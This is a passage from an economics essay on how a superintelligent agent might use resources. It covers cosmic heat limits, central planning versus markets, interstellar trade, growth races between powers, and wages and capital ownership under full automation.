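A computer that has to finish its work cannot get the full 10^30-fold gain. Computing gives off heat, which keeps the machine warmer than the space around it, so the coldest machines must also be the slowest. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation the size of a galaxy cluster, working near the lowest temperature, would need about 10^17 years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. If it had to use all its ordinary matter within 10^33 years, before protons might decay, it would run at 7.6 × 10^−6 K. By Landauer's formula, that allows about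 400,000 times as many erasures as at 3 K, which is a large gain but far less than 10^30.

The agent would also need to be extremely patient, because a 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is a return of only 5 × 10^−11 a year. It should not wait for the full gain if its chance of losing its stock is more than about one in 20 billion a year.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raised the more basic objection that order is the resource that runs out, and energy is only a rough measure of it. A system that has not yet reached its maximum entropy can absorb one bit of disorder from a computer's memory for each bit of order it has left, regardless of the temperature of space.

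Suppose an agent has a hot object and a cold one. It can run an engine between them, use the engine to clear its memory, and put the disorder into the cold object. This works until both objects reach the same temperature. Because nothing passes into the surrounding space, the temperature of space doesn't matter, and the agent could do the same work today or in a trillion years. Today's universe is full of such imbalances, including hot stars, cold planets and unburned gas.

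Waiting would start to pay only after the agent controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought all of it to a single temperature. From then on, the only difference left would be between this matter and space. The number of bits it could erase is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x

where x is the temperature of the matter divided by the temperature of space. If the agent acts when x is 2, it gets 0.31 units. If it waits until x is 1,000, it gets 992, more than 3,000 times as many. Even then, Bennett and colleagues point out that it could enclose some of the radiation in space with a little spare matter and use that as another store of order, for as long as it had matter to build containers.

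The rebuttal is convincing on its main point. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that an ordered store other than energy could be used to erase information, but assumed that making one would take work unless nature supplied it, which it does in very large amounts. Bennett and colleagues are less sure about the distant future, warning that the real background radiation contains a limited number of photons within reach, which might invalidate both sides' calculations.

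The dispute has less effect on what a patient agent does first than on when it uses its resources. On either view, the agent gains by taking control of as much matter as possible. If Bennett and colleagues are right, it doesn't need to leave that matter unused for a trillion years, and it would start computing at once if it even slightly preferred earlier results.

### Whether value has an upper limit

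In the AK model, a patient agent had no best plan because the value it could get by waiting had no limit. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *Limits to Value*, argue that such a limit exists if current physics is roughly right. *The Upper Limit of Value*, a post that summarises the paper, starts from the premise that the accessible universe is finite in volume, in time and in how much information it can store. People are physical too, so anything they value, and the thoughts with which they value it, must exist in the physical world.

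If only finitely many histories are possible and an agent assigns each one a number, at least one history has the highest number, so the agent has a best plan even without discounting. Having finitely many histories doesn't limit how good the best one can be. Physics limits how many different experiences a mind can have, but a mind could place an enormous value on one of them, as in Karnofsky's example of an experience worth 10^85 dollars.

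A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value* replied that physicists might be wrong. If someone gives even a 0.1% chance to physics that allows infinite value, the expected value is infinite. This is a serious problem for an agent that multiplies values by probabilities and counts every unit equally, because it might devote most of its resources to looking for such physics, however poor the odds. An agent whose utility levels off would not have this problem.

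Economists often assume that human utility levels off. For any curvature above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, which is also why those planners have a best plan without discounting in the earlier table. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) studies how this affects the risks people should accept for growth from AI. With a curvature of 1, utility has no ceiling, and Jones says people would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for 50 times as much consumption (*What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research). With a curvature of 2 or more, Jones finds that people are far more cautious, even if AI leads to a singularity.

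*The AI Dilemma*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends the model in Jones's paper of the same title, puts the ceilings on the value of a year of life at 7 and 6.5 times the value of today's yearly consumption. The first figure fits a utility of 7 − 1/c, which has a curvature of 2, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. A year of life is then worth 6 today and would be worth 7 with infinite consumption. Someone with this utility should refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of death, however much consumption it offers.

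A planner serving a fixed number of such people would still invest heavily at first. With Binder's return of 0.59 and a discount rate of 0.01, it would reinvest about half of output, and consumption would reach 50 times its starting level in less than fourteen years. If people had started at today's level, a year of life would then be worth 6.98, and all the galaxies within reach could raise that by at most 0.02.

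## One planner or many traders

Neither the planner who follows the Ramsey rule nor the paperclip maker buys or sells anything. Today's economy has billions of buyers and sellers, but economists often model it as if a single planner ran it. The welfare theorems, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved in 1951, give the conditions under which this is justified.

### Prices without a market

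Suppose a planner has 100 units of energy a day for two factories. One makes 12√a units of output from a units of energy, and the other makes 16√b from b units. Output is highest when an extra unit of energy would add the same amount at either factory, since otherwise the planner could increase output by moving energy from one to the other. This happens when a is 36 and b is 64. The factories then make 72 + 128 = 200 units, and one more unit of energy would add about 1 unit of output.

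This last number is the shadow price of energy, which is the planner's gain from one more unit. The planner doesn't have to charge anyone this price. But if it charged each factory manager 1 unit of output per unit of energy and told both to maximise the output they had left, one would ask for 36 units of energy and the other for 64, and the planner would not need to know either formula.

The second welfare theorem extends this to a whole economy. A plan is efficient if nobody could have more without someone else having less. For any efficient plan, some set of prices and starting division of property would lead competing firms and households to carry it out. The theorem requires that every trader is too small to influence prices, that every good has a market (including goods for future delivery), that nobody's production harms anyone else's, and that large factories have no advantage over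 small ones.

In many growth models, economists therefore solve the easier problem of a single planner, then infer interest rates and wages from the shadow prices. According to Binder, economists' standard approach is to imagine a planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity.

The theorem's conditions often fail in today's economy, notably for new ideas. Suppose a design costs 1,000 units to develop, adds 10 units to the output of each of 500 factories, and costs nothing to copy. A planner would spend 1,000 and gain 5,000. In a competitive market, the price of a copy would fall to zero and the inventor would lose the 1,000. A patent keeps the price up, but then some factories may do without the design. A single agent would develop the design and use it in every factory, and would also take into account the damage that one of its factories did to another.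 In these respects, planner models fit one superintelligent agent better than they fit today's economy.

### The socialist calculation debate

The theorem shows that the right prices exist, but not that a planner could find them. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist government could not find them. He reasoned that if the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, planners cannot tell which way of making something wastes the least.

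The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error. In the example above, a board that priced energy at 0.8 would receive requests for about 156 units when it had only 100, so it would raise the price. At 1.2, it would receive requests for about 69 units, so it would lower the price. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", and that Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to Soviet leaders in 1962.

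Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, moved the argument from calculation to knowledge in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). The facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a particular workshop, supplier or customer. In Hayek's example, retold by Acemoglu (2023), tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why. Hayek also thought that markets uncover facts nobody had before, so no one mind ever has the complete data.

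A superintelligent agent would have enough computing power to plan an entire economy. In an economy with a billion kinds of goods, each made from 100 others, a computer could work out what a production target requires by adding up the inputs, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on. A hundred rounds would take about 2 × 10^13 operations, or a fiftieth of a second at the speed that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for a human brain. Choosing among recipes for many years ahead would take far more work, but the agent would have far more computing power than one brain.

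The agent still would not make every decision centrally. If its machines were intelligent, a central computer that repeated all their thinking would have to be as powerful as all of them combined. The agent could instead send out shadow prices and let each factory do its own calculations.

Modern followers of Mises and Hayek reply that faster computers don't address the problem. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* argues that the problem has always been knowledge, not computation. The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument in July 2026, calling productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The economist DBx (2026) quoted it on the blog Cafe Hayek and added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could.

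This is a serious difficulty for a government that has to get knowledge from its citizens, but a smaller one for an agent with a copy of itself in every workshop. A copy has no reason to hide what it learns, and if its skills are stored as software, it can send them to other copies even when it can't put them into words. Knowledge would still be local and short-lived, because some machine has to make each observation and send it before it goes out of date.

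A planner would find it harder to observe what people want than to observe workshops. In a comment on Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a reader distinguishes two uses of prices. Prices help to compute a plan, which a superintelligence could probably do without them, and they show what people would give up to get something. If a planner asks who most wants a house by the sea, many people will say they do, but a price requires them to give up other things for it. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, likewise lists getting truthful answers among the serious problems for planning by AI. An agent that served people could give each of them a budget and let them bid, while it planned production itself. The reader accepts that a single unified agent would not have this problem, because it knows its own wishes.

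Another Austrian argument concerns ownership. The Financial Times had suggested that an AI with data on every transaction would "surely bury Hayek". The economist Saifedean Ammous replied, in the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), that property rights would still be missing, as Mises had explained. He argued that nobody can calculate real profit and loss without owners who gain from good decisions and lose from bad ones.

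Ammous's argument is strong against a ministry whose officials risk other people's resources, but weaker against an agent that controls everything and so bears every loss itself. If the agent uses a tonne of copper badly, it has fewer of the things it wants, and the shadow price of copper measures how many fewer. Mises accepted that an isolated farmer could choose between raising cattle and hunting without market prices. He thought this method would fail for long chains of production because no human mind could keep track of them, but that objection would not apply to a superintelligent agent that could. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, also finds that neither Mises nor Hayek clearly proved central planning impossible in principle.

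### Whether copies of one agent would trade

Economists now study a more modest version of the question: who should make decisions when AI is powerful but people still own and run firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI favours central control because it can record local knowledge that previously stayed with the people on the spot, and can process more information than any head office could before. Their model therefore predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They consider the early evidence largely consistent with this, and warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

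In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a commentary on their chapter, Goldfarb says the main change is that a headquarters can obtain local knowledge without leaving decisions to the local "entrepreneurs" who hold it. Zou accepts that AI can improve planning inside firms and governments, but thinks this works best within a competitive market that supplies prices. That may be good advice for human institutions, but a single agent that owned everything could use shadow prices instead of market prices.

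Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that markets are costly to use. A buyer must find a supplier, bargain over the price, write a contract and enforce it. A firm avoids these costs by giving orders to its own staff, but as it grows, its managers lose track of what is happening and make more mistakes. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the market.

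Copies of the agent that shared one goal would have little use for a market. The copy running a mine would gain nothing from charging a foundry more for ore, and the copy running the foundry would have no reason to exaggerate its needs. In Coase's theory, such a "firm" could grow to include the whole economy. The copies would still exchange numbers that worked like prices, but without bargaining or ownership.

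If every copy wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, the copies cooperate, but if each wants to make as many as possible itself, they are rivals despite their identical software and would need contracts like any other traders. AI could also make contracts cheaper, so Coase's theory does not imply that agents with different goals would merge into one firm.

### Signals that take years

Coordination also takes time. A signal takes less than a tenth of a second to reach the other side of Earth, but about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The table shows how long one copy must wait for another's answer, and how much a local economy would grow in that time at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year.

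| Distance between copies | Wait for an answer | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of Earth | 0.13 seconds | negligible |
| Earth to Neptune | about 8 hours | 0.05% |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | about 150-fold |
| Across the galaxy | 200,000 years | rapid growth ended long before |

On Earth and in most of the solar system, a single planner could respond to events quickly enough for industry. The delays would matter more for thinking, since 0.13 seconds would seem like a day and a half to a copy that thought a million times as fast as a person. Between stars, the speed of light makes Hayek's case for local decisions strong again, because a central order sent in response to a shortage near another star would arrive too late to help.

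Market prices would arrive just as late as a central planner's instructions. Copies of the agent that share one goal would have an advantage over distant traders, because they can agree before departure on what to do in each situation, and each can work out what the others would probably decide. Distance would therefore force the agent to decentralise its decisions, but not to create a market.

### What would be worth sending between stars

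Paul Krugman wrote *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010) in 1978 as a mathematically sound joke, calling it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". He asks how a merchant should calculate interest on cargo travelling at close to the speed of light, when time passes more slowly on the ship than on the planets.

A ship that travels at 80% of light speed between two planets four light years apart makes a round trip in ten years by the planets' clocks and six by its own. Krugman shows that a merchant should use the ten-year figure to calculate interest on the money spent on cargo, because the same money could have bought a bond at home and earned ten years' interest.

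At 3% interest, the cargo brought home must therefore sell for at least 1.03^10, or 1.34, times the cost of the cargo sent out, even if the ship is free. Competition among merchants would not bring prices closer than that. Krugman's general formula for this minimum ratio is (1 + r)^(2N), where r is the interest rate and N is the length of a one-way voyage in years by the planets' clocks.

Interest rates, unlike the prices of goods, would become equal on both planets. An investor could ship goods out, hold foreign bonds for some years, and ship other goods back. The price gap exactly covers the interest for the years of travel, so the investor would gain if the foreign bonds paid more than those at home. Competition would remove this difference in interest rates. Krugman assumes that investors foresee prices perfectly and that the planets are at rest relative to each other. A trader would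 also have to trust that people light years away would honour a bond.

A single agent faces the same calculation, with its own growth rate as the interest rate. If its resources at home grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, they grow 365-fold in ten years, so hardly any cargo would be worth a ten-year wait. After a thousand years of expansion, growth has fallen to about 0.3% a year, and waiting ten years forgoes only about 3% growth.

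Shipping goods between stars would still take a lot of energy. One kilogram moving at 80% of light speed carries about 6 × 10^16 joules, about nine billion times the energy needed to free a kilogram of iron from its ore. In principle, even making a kilogram of a rare element out of other atoms would take less. Information is therefore the most plausible cargo, apart from the machines needed to start a new colony. Scientific American's *Krugman's Theory of Interstellar Trade* notes that messages would also travel much faster than goods.

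At technological maturity, traders could not sell each other new designs, because both sides would already have them. They could still sell astronomical observations, the results of very long calculations, works of art or warnings about rivals. A seller would have to send the information years before payment could arrive, and could not take it back. Copies of one agent would share the information without payment.

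### Two powers that grow at different rates

So far the agent has had no competitor. Suppose instead that two powers start with equal economies, and each can grow at 0.8 a year if it reinvests all its output. One does, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4 a year.

| Years | Power that reinvests everything | Power that reinvests half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
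| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 55 | 55 |

The second power could stop the ratio from rising by reinvesting everything too. If it did so after two years, it would stay one year behind, and the first power's economy would remain 2.2 times as large. That gap might be enough to lose the second power a war. Binder points out that when economies double every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology. If both powers were at the limits of technology, neither could gain such a lead, but the larger one could still build more weapons.

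Binder therefore expects rivals to reinvest most of what they produce. Two powers that would each prefer to consume half could end up consuming almost nothing, because each fears falling behind. If both reinvested half, they would stay equal and consume much more, but each would need to verify what the other was building. A single planner would not face this pressure and could follow the Ramsey rule.

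### One country outgrowing the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a lead could widen even if every country saved the same share of output. It relies on hyperbolic growth, in which a larger economy grows faster. Suppose each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, and one country starts with twice the output of another, growing at 4% a year while the other grows at 2%. The first country's output would be six times the second's after 20 years and 26 times after 24 years.

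Trade weakens this argument because trading partners grow as one economy. A country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the other 75% if the rest traded among themselves. It would first need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could get there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and it estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% would be impossible, but raising the ratio of American to foreign output from 1:3 to 8:3 gives 73%.)

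The leader would also have to replace imports. No country has the whole supply chain for advanced chips, and in Forethought's example a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that loss in under two years, so a determined leader might accept it.

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI firms would earn a great deal by helping factories in Germany, for example, to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales its own firms wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

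A superintelligent agent would be better placed than a government, because its copies would not leak secrets or compete for customers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar point about AI research without human staff. They think even a small nation with a sizeable head start could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

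A coalition could also later split. If 51 of 100 equal owners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to join the first coalition. A single government could prevent such a split within its own country, and copies that share one goal would have no reason to split.

Forethought also describes a single company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought considers this unlikely but plausible. Monthly doubling is much faster than Binder's estimates for industry using known methods, but slower than his limit for a purpose-built solar power system.

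On Earth, a lead might not last, because followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought argues that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system first. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. An episode of Forethought's podcast covers reasons it might, including scarce orbital slots and material already in space, which doesn't need to be launched from Earth.

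### Racing for unclaimed stars

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers what such a race would do to the resources. In the model, colonists send out "seeds", small craft that settle at a star, grow, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonists want different things, but after a long enough race, those at the frontier are the descendants of whoever moved fastest.

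Suppose a frontier colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive. A rival that leaves earlier with 200 seeds still has two survivors and gets ahead. Others then leave earlier still, until on average only one seed from each colony survives. From then on, the frontier colonies use up star after star, but their number no longer grows.

Such colonists would devote many resources to making tougher seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, making seeds twice as good at penetrating dust raises the odds to one in a million, so a million of the better seeds are as likely to succeed as a trillion of the old ones. The colonists would skip slow projects such as collecting most of a star's light, even though these would eventually yield far more. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. But he also finds that, when the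 danger per light year is constant, even these colonists don't leave until growth at home has begun to slow.

Hanson notes that the model omits several things, including later, slower waves of colonists with different goals and possible cooperation between colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the mix of behaviours among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

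Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) estimates how much more slowly a civilisation would expand if it didn't use all its resources for expansion. It compares "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy people, with "Locusts", who only want to expand. Suppose each journey between stops covers 100 light years at almost light speed, each stop lasts 12 years, and seed production doubles every 1.2 years. Eudaimonians who keep half of what they build at each stop need one extra doubling, or 1.2 years, to launch as many seeds as the Locusts, so they expand about 1% more slowly.

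If the Locusts travel 1% faster in the same direction but start ten million light years behind, they catch up after the Eudaimonians have gone about a billion light years. If they start more than about 170 million light years behind, they do not catch up before the edge of the affectable universe (ignoring cosmic expansion along the way). The Eudaimonians could therefore travel slightly slower and still keep a large territory, provided that the Locusts were far away or could not seize occupied stars.

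An agent that controlled the solar system before any probes left could avoid the race by sending only copies with its own goal. It would have to keep that goal unchanged through every generation of copies. If a distant colony began to value its own expansion above everything else, news of the change could take thousands of years to reach home, and the colony would have spread much farther by the time anyone could respond.

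## Wages, ownership and what stays scarce

The income of people who live alongside a superintelligent agent depends on what they can sell and what they own. Suppose courts still enforce contracts, people keep their property, and the machines work for their owners. An employer can then use a machine for any job, and will hire a person only if the person costs less.

### What sets a wage when machines can do every job

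Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what such employers would pay. In his model, either people or computers can do each job. For physical jobs, he counts the energy that machinery uses as part of the computing. Some jobs take far more computing than others, but every job takes a finite amount, and the supply of computing keeps growing.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if output can keep growing only when the amount of that work also keeps growing or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and doing research. He calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. He suggests hospitality, crafts, court judgments and perhaps his own field, academic economics, as examples.

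Suppose machines do every bottleneck job except one. As computing grows, the output of the other jobs rises and the last human job becomes scarce by comparison. Its price rises until it exceeds the cost of the computing that could do the job, and owners then automate it. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still work beside them. Some supplementary jobs may stay entirely human because they never become expensive enough to automate.

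From then on, the cost of computing sets the value of human work. Suppose one unit of computing adds $2 of output an hour, and replacing a worker takes ten units. No employer will pay the worker more than $20 an hour, because ten units of computing would do the same job. Competing employers won't pay much less, because each worker they hire frees ten units for other uses. If all workers are alike, output is

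Y = A(Q + cL)

where Q is the amount of computing, L is the number of workers, c is the computing needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. The table shows an economy with 100 workers.

| Units of computing | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $200,000 | $20 | 1% |
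| 999,000 | $2,000,000 | $20 | 0.1% |

The wage doesn't fall, but it stops rising with output, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. People who do supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise the owners would automate that work.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. If a brain performs 10^16, the world's computing would have to double about 23 times before labour's share fell to 1%. That would take about 27 years if computing doubled every 1.2 years, Binder's figure for industry as a whole.

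In a version where machines also do research, better technology raises A, so wages rise. Labour's share still tends to zero because the amount of computing also grows. At technological maturity, A and wages both stop rising.

### Physical jobs that machines cannot do

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption that enough computing can do any job. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find seeing, walking and handling objects much harder than mathematics. If machines can never do some essential physical job, and a Cobb-Douglas formula combines physical and mental work, workers keep a fixed share of income forever. That share is half if the exponent on physical work is 0.5.

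If the job is merely expensive to automate, workers keep their half only for a while. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are only illustrative. Bara enters the world's computing capacity per second as if it were capacity per year, and correcting the error cuts the 92 years to about six, for an economy with only 500,000 full-time workers.

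Bara's exception could matter for AI that remained bad at controlling robots, but it does not apply to an agent with unlimited engineering ability. The human body already does every one of these jobs on about 100 watts, so physics evidently permits a machine that can do the same. Eight billion such machines would use less than a twentieth of the power the world uses today.

### Wages before full automation

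In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages change along the way. They divide human work into small tasks of different complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to how fast capital accumulates.

A simpler model shows how the race works. Suppose people spend an equal share of income on each of many tasks, and a machine does as much work as a person in any task it can do. If there are k machines per worker and they can do a fraction a of the tasks, the wage is

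w = [k(1 − a)/a]^a

measured against a wage of 1 when people do everything. (If the formula gives less than 1, people are cheaper than machines, so owners automate no further tasks and the wage stays at 1.)

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 20 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
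| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make some things plentiful and the tasks left to people become more valuable. Later, workers crowd into the few remaining tasks and wages fall. With more machines per worker, wages peak later and at a higher level.

Korinek and Suh find that if task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are highly complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If complexity has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation advances faster than the supply of capital grows. Automating research may raise the income of both workers and owners, while a shortage of something nobody can reproduce, such as land, may make wages fall further. Only the scenarios with full automation apply to a superintelligent agent.

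Restrepo seems to contradict them by proving that workers as a group earn at least as much after full automation as before it. But he compares full automation with no automation, as in the bottom and top rows of the table, and today's workers are somewhere in the middle. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*, where they doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. In the table's last column, workers who start at 50% automation lose more than three quarters of their wages.

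How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if machines can do a job in principle but computing is scarce, wages adjust smoothly. If computing is plentiful and new methods are the obstacle, wages drop overnight when somebody automates the last task a worker can do. An agent that could do every job from the start would already have the methods but be short of machines, so its effect on wages would probably be spread over several years.

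### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Economists often argue that people would still find work because of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose a robot can make 100 circuit boards or 10 baskets in an hour, and a person can make 1 board or 2 baskets. The robot gives up 10 boards for each basket it makes, while the person gives up only half a board. If the robot's owner buys baskets from the person for 5 boards each, the person earns 10 boards an hour by making baskets instead of 1 by making boards, and the owner gives up 5 boards per basket instead of 10.

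In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare a superintelligent agent trading with humans to people trading with ants. Even a far more capable agent can't use the same computer for two things at once, so it might gain from leaving some work to others.

The argument is valid, but it puts only an upper limit on the wage. Restrepo points out that when one side is much larger, it usually makes both goods and sets the price. If people can't weave all the baskets that buyers want, robots weave the rest, and competition keeps the price of a basket to at most 10 boards. At that price, a person earns 20 boards an hour, which a robot makes in 12 minutes.

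Now suppose the robot uses 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity an hour, and energy is the only thing still expensive. Twelve minutes of robot time is worth 1 kWh, so 1 kWh is the most anyone will pay for an hour of human work. The next table compares a day's wage with the cost of a day's food, which contains about 2.8 kWh of energy. It assumes growing the food takes 1,000 square metres of good land, which could otherwise hold Binder's solar film at 40 watts per square metre.

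| Item | kWh a day |
|---|---|
| Highest wage for an eight-hour day | 8 |
| Food made in a factory that turns a quarter of its electricity into food energy | 11 |
| Electricity lost by growing the food on the land instead | 960 |

The person still gains from trade, because weaving baskets for the owner pays better than making circuit boards. But the wage doesn't buy enough food to live on. More efficient robots make this worse, because a robot that uses half as much energy halves the wage. Cheaper food production helps, though the food itself still has to contain 2.8 kWh.

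The example also leaves out the time that trade takes. If explaining the job and checking the baskets takes more than 12 minutes of robot time for each hour of human work, the owner gains nothing by hiring anyone. Trammell and Korinek note that growth models usually assume that every worker finds a job, but that a very large fall in wages might cause widespread unemployment.

Restrepo replies that people could set up a zone without AI, work there as before and earn what they used to, so wages outside the zone can't be lower than that. He concedes that the argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the machines for them. He adds that wages and income from land together would still rise. In the example, whoever owns the 1,000 square metres could rent them out for up to 960 kWh a day, or 120 times the wage. Landowners could become very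 rich while people with only their labour to sell couldn't afford food.

### Work that people want from other people

Restrepo's limit on wages assumes that buyers don't care who does the work. Thompson and colleagues object that this is not true of professional sport.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing "relational sector", where a human's involvement is part of the value of what people buy. It could include teaching, nursing, therapy, crafts and restaurants. He describes how Starbucks tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

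His main argument rests on how spending changes as people get richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because people can eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more to spend on human services, and rich households already spend a lot on dining out, entertainment and education. He says labour's share of income might fall, but not to zero.

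Imas and a colleague also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many, but an AI-made print only 21% more. The experiment used present-day AI, so it can't show how people would react to far better machines. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless machine as skilled as the world's best therapists were available.

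This is the most convincing reply because it removes the upper limit on wages. If owners' incomes rise a thousandfold and they spend 5% of them on human company and craft, the people they hire could earn far more than anyone does now, even though labour's share is only 5%. But this income depends on demand from other humans who own something. If machines ended up owning the capital, they would have no evident reason to pay extra for a human waiter.

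### Who would own the machines

Even in Imas's scenario, ownership determines most incomes. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments stepped in. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich built more machines without more workers to run them, the machines became less valuable and wages rose. Full automation removes this correction because new robots don't need workers to run them.

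Suppose two families earn 5% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests 90% of this income while the other reinvests 80%. The ratio between their fortunes takes about 139 years to double. At Binder's return of 59% a year, it takes about 12 years.

Income and wealth are already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorer half's main asset is often a house, which would be of little use to an automated economy.

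Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For decades they have grown by importing machines that make their workers more productive, but robots can work anywhere. Natural resources would help some poor countries, although they account for only about 5% of world income today. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start, saved most, took the right amount of risk and stopped their heirs from spending the fortune.

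Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share can rise or fall a lot without going to zero. He says it reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if capital grows forever. Capital grows forever only if its return always exceeds wear and obsolescence plus the return that savers demand. If new models make old machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% however many machines there are.

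This is a good objection to assuming that labour's share will vanish soon, but it is weaker for the agent considered here. Restrepo derives perfect substitution from full automation instead of assuming it, and obsolescence mostly ends at technological maturity. Capital on Earth would indeed stop growing when sites and energy ran short. But Albrecht's main model contains only capital and labour, so any income that capital doesn't earn must go to workers. In an economy short of sites, that income would go to site owners.

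### Taxing or sharing capital

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. Their reason for taxing inheritances is that people care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so the tax does less to discourage saving. They also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth, and helping small investors buy into fast-growing private firms. They mention Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into one or a few publicly traded companies and regulate them like utilities.

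A tax in one country would drive capital abroad. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all new investment in a country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this will happen within a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement, and they aren't confident that governments would reach one.

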